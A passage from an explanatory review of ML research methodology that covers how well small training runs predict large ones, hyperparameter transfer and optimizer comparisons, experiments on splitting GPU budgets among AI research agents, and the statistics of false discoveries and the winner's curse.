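Two other improvements need no extra training. In a test with several small model sizes, averaging the scores of a model's last few saved versions raised the share of correct choices by 2.4 percentage points. Using only the 16 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test with the best signal-to-noise ratio, instead of all of them, raised it by 2.6 points.

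### When equal settings are unfair

In most comparisons of data, researchers train every small model with the same hyperparameters, but a company will later tune its large model's hyperparameters to suit the data it has chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore compared small models with large ones tuned separately for each of 23 data recipes. They completed more than 20,000 training runs.

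The most important setting was the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In one comparison, raising it slightly reversed the ranking of two versions of the same web text, one of which had been more strictly deduplicated. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and tuned large models was below 0.75.

The reason is visible in a single update. If η is the learning rate, the loss changes by about

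−η × alignment + (η²/2) × curvature

where alignment measures how well the training data pulls the model towards better performance on the test data, and curvature measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose that one recipe has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 4, and another has 0.9 and 2. The first is better at any learning rate below 0.1 and the second is better above it.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual learning rate, so that alignment dominates. The resulting models perform poorly, but they only need to rank the data correctly. The rank correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models. In the one-stage model, raising r from 0.75 to 0.92 increases the expected gain by 23% without extra compute. The method applies to training that uses each text once, and Wang and colleagues leave repeated data and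 changing data mixtures to later work.

*DataDecide* used fixed settings for its large models, so its 80% figure may be a poor estimate for a company that tunes its final model.

### Tiny models need the most tuning

For questions of model design, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small runs have a bad reputation mainly because they are poorly tuned. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and looked for a scaling law, a regular curve relating loss to size and data. They saw no regularity when they kept the best of 4 hyperparameter combinations at each size, and 16 combinations were still too few. The curve became visible with 64 and accurate with 256.

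Larger models are easier to tune because more settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Sixteen random tries on the smaller model therefore have the same chance of including a good combination, about 73%, as four tries on the larger one.

Testing an idea at a tiny size can take hundreds of runs, but it can still be worthwhile because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. One run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations of settings at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters takes about a third of the compute of one billion-parameter run. But a researcher who gives each idea a single tiny run may mostly be measuring how well the default settings suit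 it.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, the standard design for language models. These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. The original design put them after each main step, while today's models put them before it. The field took nearly three years to settle the question. The small experiments, which used about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model, also favored the modern design, which was easier to tune and improved faster over the sizes tested.

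The researchers already knew the accepted answer, which makes this case less clear-cut. When they let each design's curve level off at its own loss, the curves predicted that the old design would eventually do better. They gave more weight to the sizes they had measured than to this prediction, which was reasonable but took judgment.

### Rankings that reverse

Some reversals remain even after careful tuning. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how many times to repeat a small dataset. At 35 million parameters, 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based collection gave a lower loss than 24. At 80 million, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 passes, a large difference in this kind of work. The larger model is only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, so even a proxy close to the target size can favor the wrong choice.

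The best optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, can also depend on the batch size, which is how many tokens the model processes before each update. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), KL-SOAP-H performed best with 128,000 tokens per update and ShampooH performed best with 2 million, even though the researchers retuned both for each batch size. Large companies that spread training over many chips tend to use large batches, so researchers who test small batches on a few GPUs could pick the wrong optimizer.

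Rankings also change during a single run. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and some methods benefit from this more than others. Wen, Hall and colleagues (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025) found that optimizers' loss curves could cross several times during this phase. They recommend comparing only finished runs, which successive halving can't do because it stops some runs early.

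### Fitting a curve through several sizes

A ranking at one size can't reveal that a candidate is catching up. Researchers can look for this by testing each candidate at several sizes and extending the trend. A common formula is

L(C) = E + b / C^k

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and b and k set how fast the model approaches it. Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous drop, so three sizes are enough to make a prediction by hand.

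Suppose that a company tests two designs, X and Y, using 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and that the final run will use 10,000. These numbers are invented:

| Compute | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Loss of Y if the third result is 0.02 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 3.13 | 3.12 | 3.16 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 3.06 | 3.01 | 3.08 |

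The loss of X drops by 0.50 and then by half as much, 0.25. At that rate, the next two drops should be about 0.125 and 0.063, bringing the loss to 3.06. The loss of Y drops by 0.50 and then by 60% as much, 0.30, so its next two drops should be 0.18 and 0.108. Y has a higher loss than X at every size tested but should have a lower loss in the final run.

In the last column, an error of 0.02 in one result becomes an error of 0.06 in the prediction and makes X look better. Wen and colleagues found that a single badly chosen hyperparameter could produce differences of about this size and change how optimizers rank. Solving for the formula's three unknowns also uses all three results, so none is left to check whether the formula fits.

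This sensitivity may explain why none of the eight curve-fitting methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried in *DataDecide* chose data more accurately than ranking the recipes at one model size with the same compute. The trends often crossed, but the team couldn't easily tell real crossings from noise. Lourie and colleagues found that their curves predicted well at about ten times the size of the models they had fitted, but at larger sizes, estimates from different samples of runs disagreed widely.

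Careful extrapolation can reach much further. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But it warns that small runs alone can't prove that a trend continues at larger sizes. Even a company that does most of its research on small models therefore needs some near-frontier runs to check.

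### Muon, an idea from a tiny model

The optimizer Muon began in the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people try to train a 124-million-parameter language model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, or from 6 GPU-hours to about 0.2.

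Most of this 31-fold speedup came from existing ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing ideas contributed a factor of 3.0, and inventions contributed a factor of 1.6. Sorting ideas into these categories takes some judgment, and the records don't include failed attempts. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records were inventions. Four records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, all for fairly modest changes.

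The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and rescales the whole update so that it is about equally strong in every independent direction. Moonshot AI later used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the speedrun model. So an idea from a run of a few GPU-hours can work at the largest scale. But this doesn't show how much compute the variant saved, because measuring that would require training a second Kimi K2 with AdamW.

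Controlled comparisons disagree about how many tokens new optimizers save compared with AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimizers on models of up to about 500 million parameters and used the trends to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion. At 100 million parameters, AdamW needed 1.4 times as many tokens as the best new optimizers, including Muon, to reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion, it needed only 1.1 times as many. From their fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

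Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with no such decline. The advantage quickly disappeared when the researchers scaled the settings incorrectly. They note that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a small tuning error can hide the entire gain.

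### Transferring settings to a larger model

Their method builds on the maximal update parametrization, or μP. In a wider layer, each output adds up more inputs, so the same change to every parameter has a larger total effect. μP adjusts the learning rate and starting values so that an update changes a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, a layer six times as wide gets one-sixth of the learning rate. Researchers can then tune a narrow model and calculate the settings for a wide one from the result. Other optimizers need different rules, and Qiu and colleagues say some earlier tests of Muon wrongly used Adam's rules.

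Basic μP covers only width. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that settings tuned on a small 12-layer image model transferred well to three larger models of similar depth, but not to a much deeper one.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers who found Muon's shrinking advantage, suggests that the settings at least partly caused it. The paper introduces Hyperball, a method that fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update. With Hyperball, Muon's advantage over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. The best learning rate also varied by a factor of only 1.4 across widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 without Hyperball. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball still reached a lower loss than AdamW, although the team chose the hyperparameters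 for both by hand.

*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) argues that changing Muon's learning rate during training can reproduce Hyperball's behavior. If so, the original small runs gave an accurate result for Muon, and the rule for setting up the larger runs was at fault. A researcher who had seen only the first study could have dropped a good idea.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The opposite mistake is to reject an idea because it does little for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes only a minor share of the past decade's efficiency gains to improvements that help equally at every size. Much of the progress came from ideas such as the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method used as a baseline, because one that scales badly falls further behind as models grow.

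An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's abilities only if it has enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might then invent far better algorithms, but the company would not benefit until it had more chips.

A company can still spot an idea whose advantage grows with scale if the growth is already visible in small runs. For example, a researcher can notice the trend if the idea saves 2% of the compute in one run, 4% in a run with ten times the compute and 8% in a run with a hundred times the compute.

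### Reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how well early results predict later ones. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

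R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^b)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and b sets how steeply the score rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000.

This extrapolation is much shorter than the thousandfold one for training on text, and its "small run" is the first half of the large one. The team also had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because they made the fit less stable. Even its early comparisons of methods used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, at least 12 times as much as one of Hugging Face's tests for SmolLM3.

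Stopping the runs sooner would have favored methods that did worse in the end. Small batches led at first, but larger ones overtook them and reached a higher ceiling. Letting the model write longer solutions also slowed early progress but raised the final score. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so one run per method can't reliably detect an improvement smaller than that.

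Predictions are less reliable when the training tasks and the test tasks differ. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to two runs and then continued both runs to nearly twice the compute. One kept improving steadily, while the other, which trained on programming as well as mathematics, began to level off. The predictions held for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

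Better measures of performance may also make small runs more predictive. In reinforcement learning outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that average reward changes too irregularly to extrapolate well. Replacing it with an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players, allowed reliable predictions at up to 100 times the compute.

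*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that language models with a lower loss on ordinary text before reinforcement learning also do better after it. This loss can help a company choose which model to train further. To compare the highest scores that different reinforcement learning methods can reach, the company still needs runs long enough for the scores to start leveling off.

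## Experiments with agents that share a fixed GPU budget

Even if small runs predict large ones well, a company still has to decide how many agents should share its chips. In 2026, several research groups tested this by giving different numbers of agents the same GPU budget. A few agents usually do better than one, especially if they can build on each other's results. The gains often level off after a handful of agents, and nobody has yet tried increasing the number of agents a hundredfold on the same chips.

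### One to eight workers

The most detailed test comes from Meta. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that can use many GPUs at once. The team tested it on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset, and ran each one three times with different random seeds. They scored the agent by percentile rank, which is the share of the other entries it would have beaten.

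AIRA2 has a central program and several workers, each an AI agent with its own H200, an Nvidia GPU with more memory than the H100. When a worker is free, the central program picks an earlier solution from a shared pool, with high-scoring solutions more likely to be picked, and gives it to the worker to improve. In 15% of cases, it gives the worker two solutions to combine. The worker writes, runs and debugs the code, and its result goes into the pool for the others to use. As in ASHA, no worker has to wait for another to finish.

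| Workers, each with one GPU | Percentile rank after 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

After 24 hours, four workers are 14.4 points ahead of one, but going from four to eight adds only 0.6 points. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so the results for four and eight workers are indistinguishable. These comparisons favor the larger groups, because eight workers use eight times as many GPU-hours as one in the same time.

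The lead of eight workers over one is smaller when both use the same number of GPU-hours. With 24 GPU-hours, eight workers run for three hours each and score 59.9, while one worker runs for 24 hours and scores 56.8. The lead grows from 3.1 points to 5.2 at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. A single worker needs six days, twice the paper's standard run length, to use 144 GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a lone worker tends to get stuck refining one kind of solution, while eight workers start with a more varied pool. Eight workers do slightly worse at first, while they build up that pool.

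Eight workers may still be too many for these budgets. Four workers use 96 GPU-hours in 24 hours and average 71.2 over the 30 tasks. Eight workers use the same amount in 12 hours and average about 68.8. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no reason to prefer eight. Four workers also score as well after 288 GPU-hours as eight do after 576.

When the eight workers shared nothing, they leveled off at about the same score as a single worker, although they reached it sooner. After 72 hours they had used eight times as much compute as the single worker and were less than two points ahead. This fits the theory of shared testing, in which isolated testers gain no speedup. But these workers also started from scratch after every submission, whereas the single worker could build on its own earlier solutions. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference sharing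 would make if the eight workers could also build on their own earlier solutions.

Every worker kept a whole GPU throughout, so adding workers reduced only how long each one could work. A worker with three hours can't train a model for longer than that, but it still has the full speed and memory of an H200. AIRA2's results therefore don't show what happens when a larger group has to shrink its runs.

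### A rule for the number of workers

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for one, two, four and eight workers:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

P is the percentile rank, N is the number of workers, and t is the hours each works. The fitted constants are γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, and base-10 logarithms reproduce the measured scores. Adding workers or hours has diminishing returns because the formula is logarithmic.

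A budget of C GPU-hours requires N × t = C, so more workers means less time for each. To find the best split, let x = βN and y = γt. Their product is βγC, which stays the same however the company splits the budget. The score depends on log(1 + x) × log(1 + y). Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

(1 + x)/x × ln(1 + x) = (1 + y)/y × ln(1 + y)

Both sides are the same function, and it always rises, so they can be equal only if x = y. Then βN = γt, and replacing t with C/N gives the best number of workers:

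N* = √(γC/β)

For 24 GPU-hours, the best number of workers is √(2.631 × 24 / 4.854) ≈ 3.6, or about four workers for six hours each. For 576 GPU-hours, it is about 18 workers for 32 hours each. Making the budget 24 times as large makes the best number of workers only about five times as large.

Eighteen workers is well beyond the eight that the team tested. The formula also predicts that going from eight to 18 would hardly matter:

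| How to spend 576 GPU-hours | Predicted percentile rank |
|---|---|
| 1 worker for 576 hours | 70.4 |
| 8 workers for 72 hours | 78.0 |
| 18 workers for 32 hours | 78.5 |
| 100 workers for 5.8 hours | 76.0 |
| 576 workers for 1 hour | 65.3 |

The formula predicts a gain of half a point from eight workers to 18, which is smaller than its two-point overestimate for eight workers. The last two rows are even more speculative. The formula assumes that enough workers would reach a perfect score however little time each had, which can't be true if a useful training run takes several hours. The square root in the rule also comes from the form of the equation, in which workers and hours play the same role, while the data determine only the constants.

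Those constants change with the language model, which was Gemini 3.0 in the results above. For Gemini 3.1, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the same β and fitted a γ of 0.481, which lowers the best number of workers to two for 24 GPU-hours and eight for 576 GPU-hours. They stress that the preference for parallel work is specific to their system, and that most parallel systems lose efficiency when they split a fixed budget among more workers.

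### Four agents for the price of one

Other experiments hold the agents' thinking constant instead of GPU-hours. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave one agent $20 or $40 to spend on tokens, depending on the task, and compared it with four separate agents that split the same amount. They ran each arrangement three times on four tasks:

| Task | One agent, with standard deviation | Four separate agents | Team of four that forgets |
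|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry contest (score in thousands, higher is better) | 795 ± 210 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Speeding up a program for a simulated chip (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 ± 197 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle (score, higher is better) | 64.0 ± 6.2 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model (loss, lower is better) | 0.980 ± 0.003 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

The four separate agents did better on three tasks but gained nothing on the language model, which is the same five-minute training task as in Karpathy's loop. The spread of the results helps explain this, because the best of four random draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If an agent with a quarter of the budget did as well as one with all of it, taking the best of four would improve the results by about 216, 203 and 6.4 on the three tasks and 0.003 on the language model. The actual improvements were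 169, 206 and 6.2 on the three tasks and less than 0.001 on the language model.

Three runs are too few to measure a spread well, but the match suggests that the four agents gained mainly from having several chances at a good result. On the language model, every run ended in nearly the same place, so picking the best one could make little difference.

It also suggests that most of a lone agent's budget achieved little, and the logs support this. On the chip task, single agents proposed no new solution in 532 of their 763 completed turns. In nearly all of those 532 turns, the agent said it had reached a plateau and stopped. On the contest task, the typical edit shrank from about 100 lines of code to a few over the session.

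The team in the last column shares its solutions, and three times during the budget it discards everything except the best one. Four new agents with empty memories then continue from it. To test the effect of forgetting, Tan and colleagues let agents that had stopped improving on the contest task make 30 more proposals each. A single agent improved its score by 1.6% if it kept its memory and by 4.5% if it started fresh, at about half the cost. For a team of four, the figures were 1.4% and 9.2%. So part of the apparent benefit of having more agents comes from starting fresh, which a single agent can also do.

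In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 13 research and engineering tasks. With the same token budget, the best of four short runs scored higher on average than one long run on nine tasks, lower on three and the same on one. They found that an agent tends to settle early into one family of solutions, which they call an idea basin. On one task, eight identical agents ended with scores between 68 and 100.

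Their remedy uses parallel agents only some of the time. Four agents start, and the best one continues alone. After a third of the budget, and again after two-thirds, four new agents take over its files but not its conversation. Each gets about 6% of the budget, and the best one continues. This method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for four separate runs and 0.47 for one long run. On 11 of the tasks, clearing the conversation alone raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, trying four continuations alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

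Both experiments hold inference compute constant, so neither measures how to share scarce GPUs. Several of the tasks don't need a GPU for testing. But the results do show that comparing many agents with a single agent whose performance has degraded over a long run overstates the benefit of using more agents.

### When agents share their results

Sharing doesn't always help either. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents write GPU kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a GPU. They compared agents that worked independently, agents that shared what they learned, and agents that shared what they learned and had different research roles. The study produced seven usable comparisons across four kernels and two language models.

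Sharing alone produced a faster kernel than independent work in five of the seven cases. In the other two, both with the weaker model, the kernel took 31% and 13% longer to run. Agents with different roles produced the fastest kernels in all seven cases, with running times 2% to 28% shorter than those of independent agents' kernels. A finding can mislead an agent whose code differs from the code that produced it, and sharing can draw agents towards the same idea. Different roles may keep their ideas varied, but the experiment didn't measure how varied they were. Zhou and colleagues ran each comparison only once and did not match total compute across the setups.

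*KernelArc* (2026) comes closer to the budget identity by fixing the number of solutions the agents can test. With 100 tests in total, two agents with an unlimited shared memory produced a kernel about twice as fast as a single agent's. When the system limited that memory to 16 entries, their advantage shrank to 28%. Four agents, with 25 tests each, were not consistently better than two. These results come from one kernel and five runs per arrangement.

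*AutoScientists* comes closest to testing many researchers on one chip. Its nine agents take turns on a single H100. Three of them only analyze results and propose experiments, and the agents criticize each other's proposals before any experiment runs on the GPU. On 24 biomedical tasks, the agents reached an average percentile of 74.4, compared with 66.1 for one agent running Karpathy's loop with the same experiment compute. The standard errors are 6 to 7 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

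On the small language model, the team needed 34 runs to reach a loss that the single agent reached after 65. When the team's agents couldn't see each other's results, they ended at a loss of 0.983, compared with 0.978 when they could, using the same total compute. Since the extra agents couldn't add runs, they must have helped by choosing better ones. However, a single agent might have closed some of the gap if it had spent as many tokens on planning as the team did.

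Adding agents to an already large team can lower its score. Wang and colleagues tested single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. On every task, the score fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents working alone. Agents quickly copied their teammates' best solutions, which helped small teams but made large ones converge on a single approach.

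On the kernel task, each agent in the team of 100 had its own H100 for testing, and another 40 GPUs ran the language model. So coordination alone can make adding agents harmful, even when they don't have to compete for hardware. The evidence is limited, though, because the largest team was run only once or twice per task. A better message board might also have helped, since this one listed only the newest 100 posts and those an agent hadn't read.

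Wang and colleagues also compared working longer with working in parallel. On one task, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared their work for six hours scored 57.4, and the better of two separate agents scored 57.6, so the gain on this task came from a second attempt rather than from sharing.

### Getting results sooner

SkyPilot, which makes open-source software for running jobs on many computers, connected one agent running Karpathy's loop to 16 GPUs. In eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 runs, of which about 700 gave valid results, and lowered the loss from 1.003 to 0.974. The company reports that one GPU would have taken 72 hours, nine times as long.

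This result comes from a single run by a company promoting its own product, and the company simulated the 72-hour comparison instead of running it. The ninefold speedup is the ratio of about 90 runs an hour to about ten, and it measures only elapsed time. The parallel search used 16 GPUs for eight hours, or 128 GPU-hours, while a single GPU would have used 72 GPU-hours. The parallel search therefore used 78% more GPU time to reach the same loss.

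The agent also changed how it searched. It could test combinations, such as three values of one setting with four values of another, in a single batch of 12 runs instead of trying one change at a time. This can reveal settings that work well only together. In another batch, it compared six model widths and saw that wider models were better. One GPU could run the same 12 combinations in an hour, and an agent that sees each result before choosing the next run can skip combinations that look hopeless, which isn't possible when a whole batch is chosen in advance.

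The new chips also introduced a bias. Three of the 16 GPUs were H200s, which completed about 9% more training steps in five minutes. The same settings scored about 0.005 better on them, a bigger improvement than the agent made in any later phase of its search. The agent noticed the difference and began to screen ideas on the H100s and check the best ones on the H200s. One learning-rate setting sometimes won on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s.

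Most of the progress came early. The first 200 runs lowered the loss by 0.022, the next 500 by 0.007 and the last 210 by less than 0.0001. A company that adds GPUs late in such a search will finish more runs quickly but barely lower the loss.

Whether more agents could make better use of the same chips depends on how long the runs take. In the SkyPilot experiment, 90 five-minute runs an hour used 7.5 of the 16 available GPU-hours for training, so more than half the chip time went on setup, failures and waiting. A second agent might have used some of that time. With *AutoScientists*, four GPUs made each run of the small language model only 2.2 times as fast as one GPU did, because the agents' thinking took as long as before.

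*Athanor* (2026) describes the opposite situation, in which agents spent most of their time waiting for results. In a four-day campaign of research on further training for language models, jobs held GPUs for 3,086 GPU-hours. The agents were working for only about 9% of the time, and GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. More agents could have suggested different runs, but there was almost no spare GPU time for additional ones.

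### Why the results differ

The experiments use the word "budget" for different things:

| Experiment | Comparison | What stays equal |
|---|---|---|
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 1, 4 and 8 workers | GPU-hours, with a whole GPU per worker |
| Tan and colleagues | 1 and 4 agents | Spending on tokens |
| *KernelArc* | 1, 2 and 4 agents | Number of solutions tested |
| *AutoScientists* | 1 and 9 agents | Experiment compute |
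| Wang and colleagues | Teams of different sizes, 100 agents in total | Number of agents and their working hours |
| SkyPilot | 1 and 16 GPUs, one agent | The final loss |

The best number of agents depends on whether tokens or GPU-hours are in short supply. An agent gains little from more tokens if it spends most of its time waiting for a GPU, or from more GPU-hours if it has run out of ideas.

The best strategy also depends on how easy improvements are to find. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks, with the same language model and 100 runs per attempt. Karpathy's simple loop nearly matched the best strategy, a far more complicated search that pursues several lines of work. The simple loop did well on tasks where small changes often helped and stalled where most changes failed. An agent that started with the simple loop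 and broadened its search only when it got stuck did better than either.

This may be why four separate agents gained nothing on the small language model. The model offers many easy improvements at first, so one agent does nearly as well as four. Once those are gone, a broader search becomes more valuable. When the agents in *AutoScientists* continued from a model they had already improved, they found seven more improvements in 93 runs, while a single agent found none in 100. But variety isn't enough by itself. Zou and colleagues found no significant link between how many different kinds of solution an agent tried and how well it did.

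Better language models may need fewer parallel agents. AIRA2's rule recommends fewer than half as many workers with Gemini 3.1 as with Gemini 3.0. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a stronger model on eight tasks, teams of ten kept a clear advantage over separate agents on only two. A strong model working alone often comes close to the best possible score, which leaves less for teammates to add. On harder problems, the same model might still need teammates.

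### What a hundredfold test would need

Experiments that go from one agent to eight or nine provide little evidence about going from 100 to 10,000. A direct test could give teams of 3, 30 and 300 agents the same budget of 16 GPUs for four days, or 1,536 GPU-hours per team. Each agent's equal share would fall from 512 GPU-hours in the smallest team to about five in the largest.

The size of the runs would matter a great deal. With five-minute runs on one GPU, each of the 300 agents could do about 60. If a useful run took eight GPU-hours, the whole group could do only 192, fewer than one per agent. Some versions of the test should fix the run size and make agents compete for the limited number of runs, while others should let agents shrink their runs. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a large group did badly because its runs were too small or because its agents interfered with each other.

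The experimenters would also need to keep the rules for sharing results and allocating chips the same, and to give the small group some of the advantages that large groups get by accident. In one version, the three agents would start fresh as often as the larger groups add new agents. In another, they would think longer about each run, so that they used as many tokens as the 300 do. If the 300 still did better, the likelier reason would be their number rather than their extra thinking.

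A group of 300 agents produces more candidates, which gives it more chances of a lucky score. The experimenters should judge the final choice with fresh runs on data that the agents never saw, since AIRA2's long searches stopped improving without a hidden evaluation. They should also test it on a larger model, because agents with five GPU-hours each may find tricks that help only small models.

Each arrangement would need about 16 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two arrangements. Testing three arrangements would then take about 74,000 GPU-hours, or $110,000 to $220,000 at the prices Denain and Wu assume. Inference for the agents could cost far more. In the campaign that *Athanor* describes, inference cost about $1,100 and GPU time $10,800. With a hundred times as many agents, each using as much inference as before, inference would cost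 about $110,000 for a single campaign, ten times as much as the GPU time they shared.

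## False discoveries when many researchers run small experiments

When a large group of researchers shares a fixed compute budget, it runs more experiments, each smaller and therefore noisier, so more results look good by luck. The company then has to spend compute checking which improvements are real, or it will build on changes that do nothing.

### Noise between training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data with different random seeds usually gives slightly different scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared training recipes without accounting for this variation. When the researchers changed only the seed, the scores varied about twice as much as the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points for 1,000 questions.

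The main source of noise differs between projects. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven extra models to look for it and concluded that the initial weights mattered a lot and randomness during training very little. Even with the same seed, GPUs don't always give exactly the same result.

If a researcher trains the old and new versions once each and keeps the better one, they have a 50% chance of keeping a change that does nothing. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tried this with a small model and a change that only renamed a variable in the code. They accepted the change in 8 of 20 trials.

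An automated loop can instead compare each new run with the best score so far. Useless changes then become less and less likely to pass, because the score they have to beat was itself lucky, but some still do. The second run has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. In a night of 100 useless edits, about four would set a new record, and the final best score would be about 2.5 standard deviations of noise better than the true one.

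### How many positive results are false

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. Suppose 10% of ideas are equally good and the rest do nothing. A company tests 1,000 ideas with 80% power, and accepts an idea if noise alone would produce a result that good at most 2.5% of the time. About 80 of the 100 good ideas pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones.

The company could instead spend the same budget on 4,000 tests a quarter of the size. If the noise averages out as tests get larger, the typical error in each small test is twice as large. The gain from a good idea therefore falls from 2.8 to 1.4 times the typical error. A result still has to exceed 1.96 times the typical error to pass, so a good idea now passes only 29% of the time.

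| Tests, with the same total compute | Power | True finds | False finds | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 80 | 22 | 22% |
| 4,000, a quarter of the size | 29% | 115 | 90 | 44% |
| 16,000, a sixteenth of the size | 10% | 166 | 360 | 68% |

Running more tests requires more ideas, which extra researchers can supply. The first 3,000 extra ideas produce 35 more true discoveries and 68 more false ones. To tell them apart, the company could retest every positive result at full size. This would increase compute by about 10% for the first plan, 21% for the second and 53% for the third.

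A false discovery share of 22% is not unusual. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives the same figure for a typical organization that tests changes to its products, where about 10% of ideas succeed.

The share of false discoveries rises quickly if a larger group also has worse ideas. If only 1% of ideas are good, 1,000 full-size tests give 8 true finds and 25 false ones. Gains can also shrink during a search. *Rehearse* (2026) examines logs from AutoSOTA, in which agents propose changes to improve a score. In the first two rounds, 70% of the changes helped, but from the sixth round on, 43% did. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If the noise stays the same, detecting a gain a twelfth as large takes 144 times as many runs.

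### The winner's curse

Even when the idea with the highest score is good, it's probably less good than it looks. It likely had good luck as well as merit, and the luck won't repeat. This is called the winner's curse.

Suppose that the measured gain is the true gain plus an independent random error, and that both follow normal distributions. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains and e that of the errors. The measured gains then have variance s² + e². If an idea's measured gain is m above that of the average idea, its expected true gain above the average is

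m × s² / (s² + e²)

The fraction is the share of variation in results that comes from real differences between ideas. In this model, the predictive correlation, r, is s / √(s² + e²), so the fraction is r². If r is 0.6, we should expect only 36% of the winner's measured gain to be real.

This changes how the three plans from the one-stage model look to the company that runs them:

| Plan | r | Winner's measured gain | Share that is real (r²) | Expected true gain |
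|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 small runs | 0.3 | 10.8s | 9% | 0.97s |
| 100 medium runs | 0.6 | 4.2s | 36% | 1.51s |
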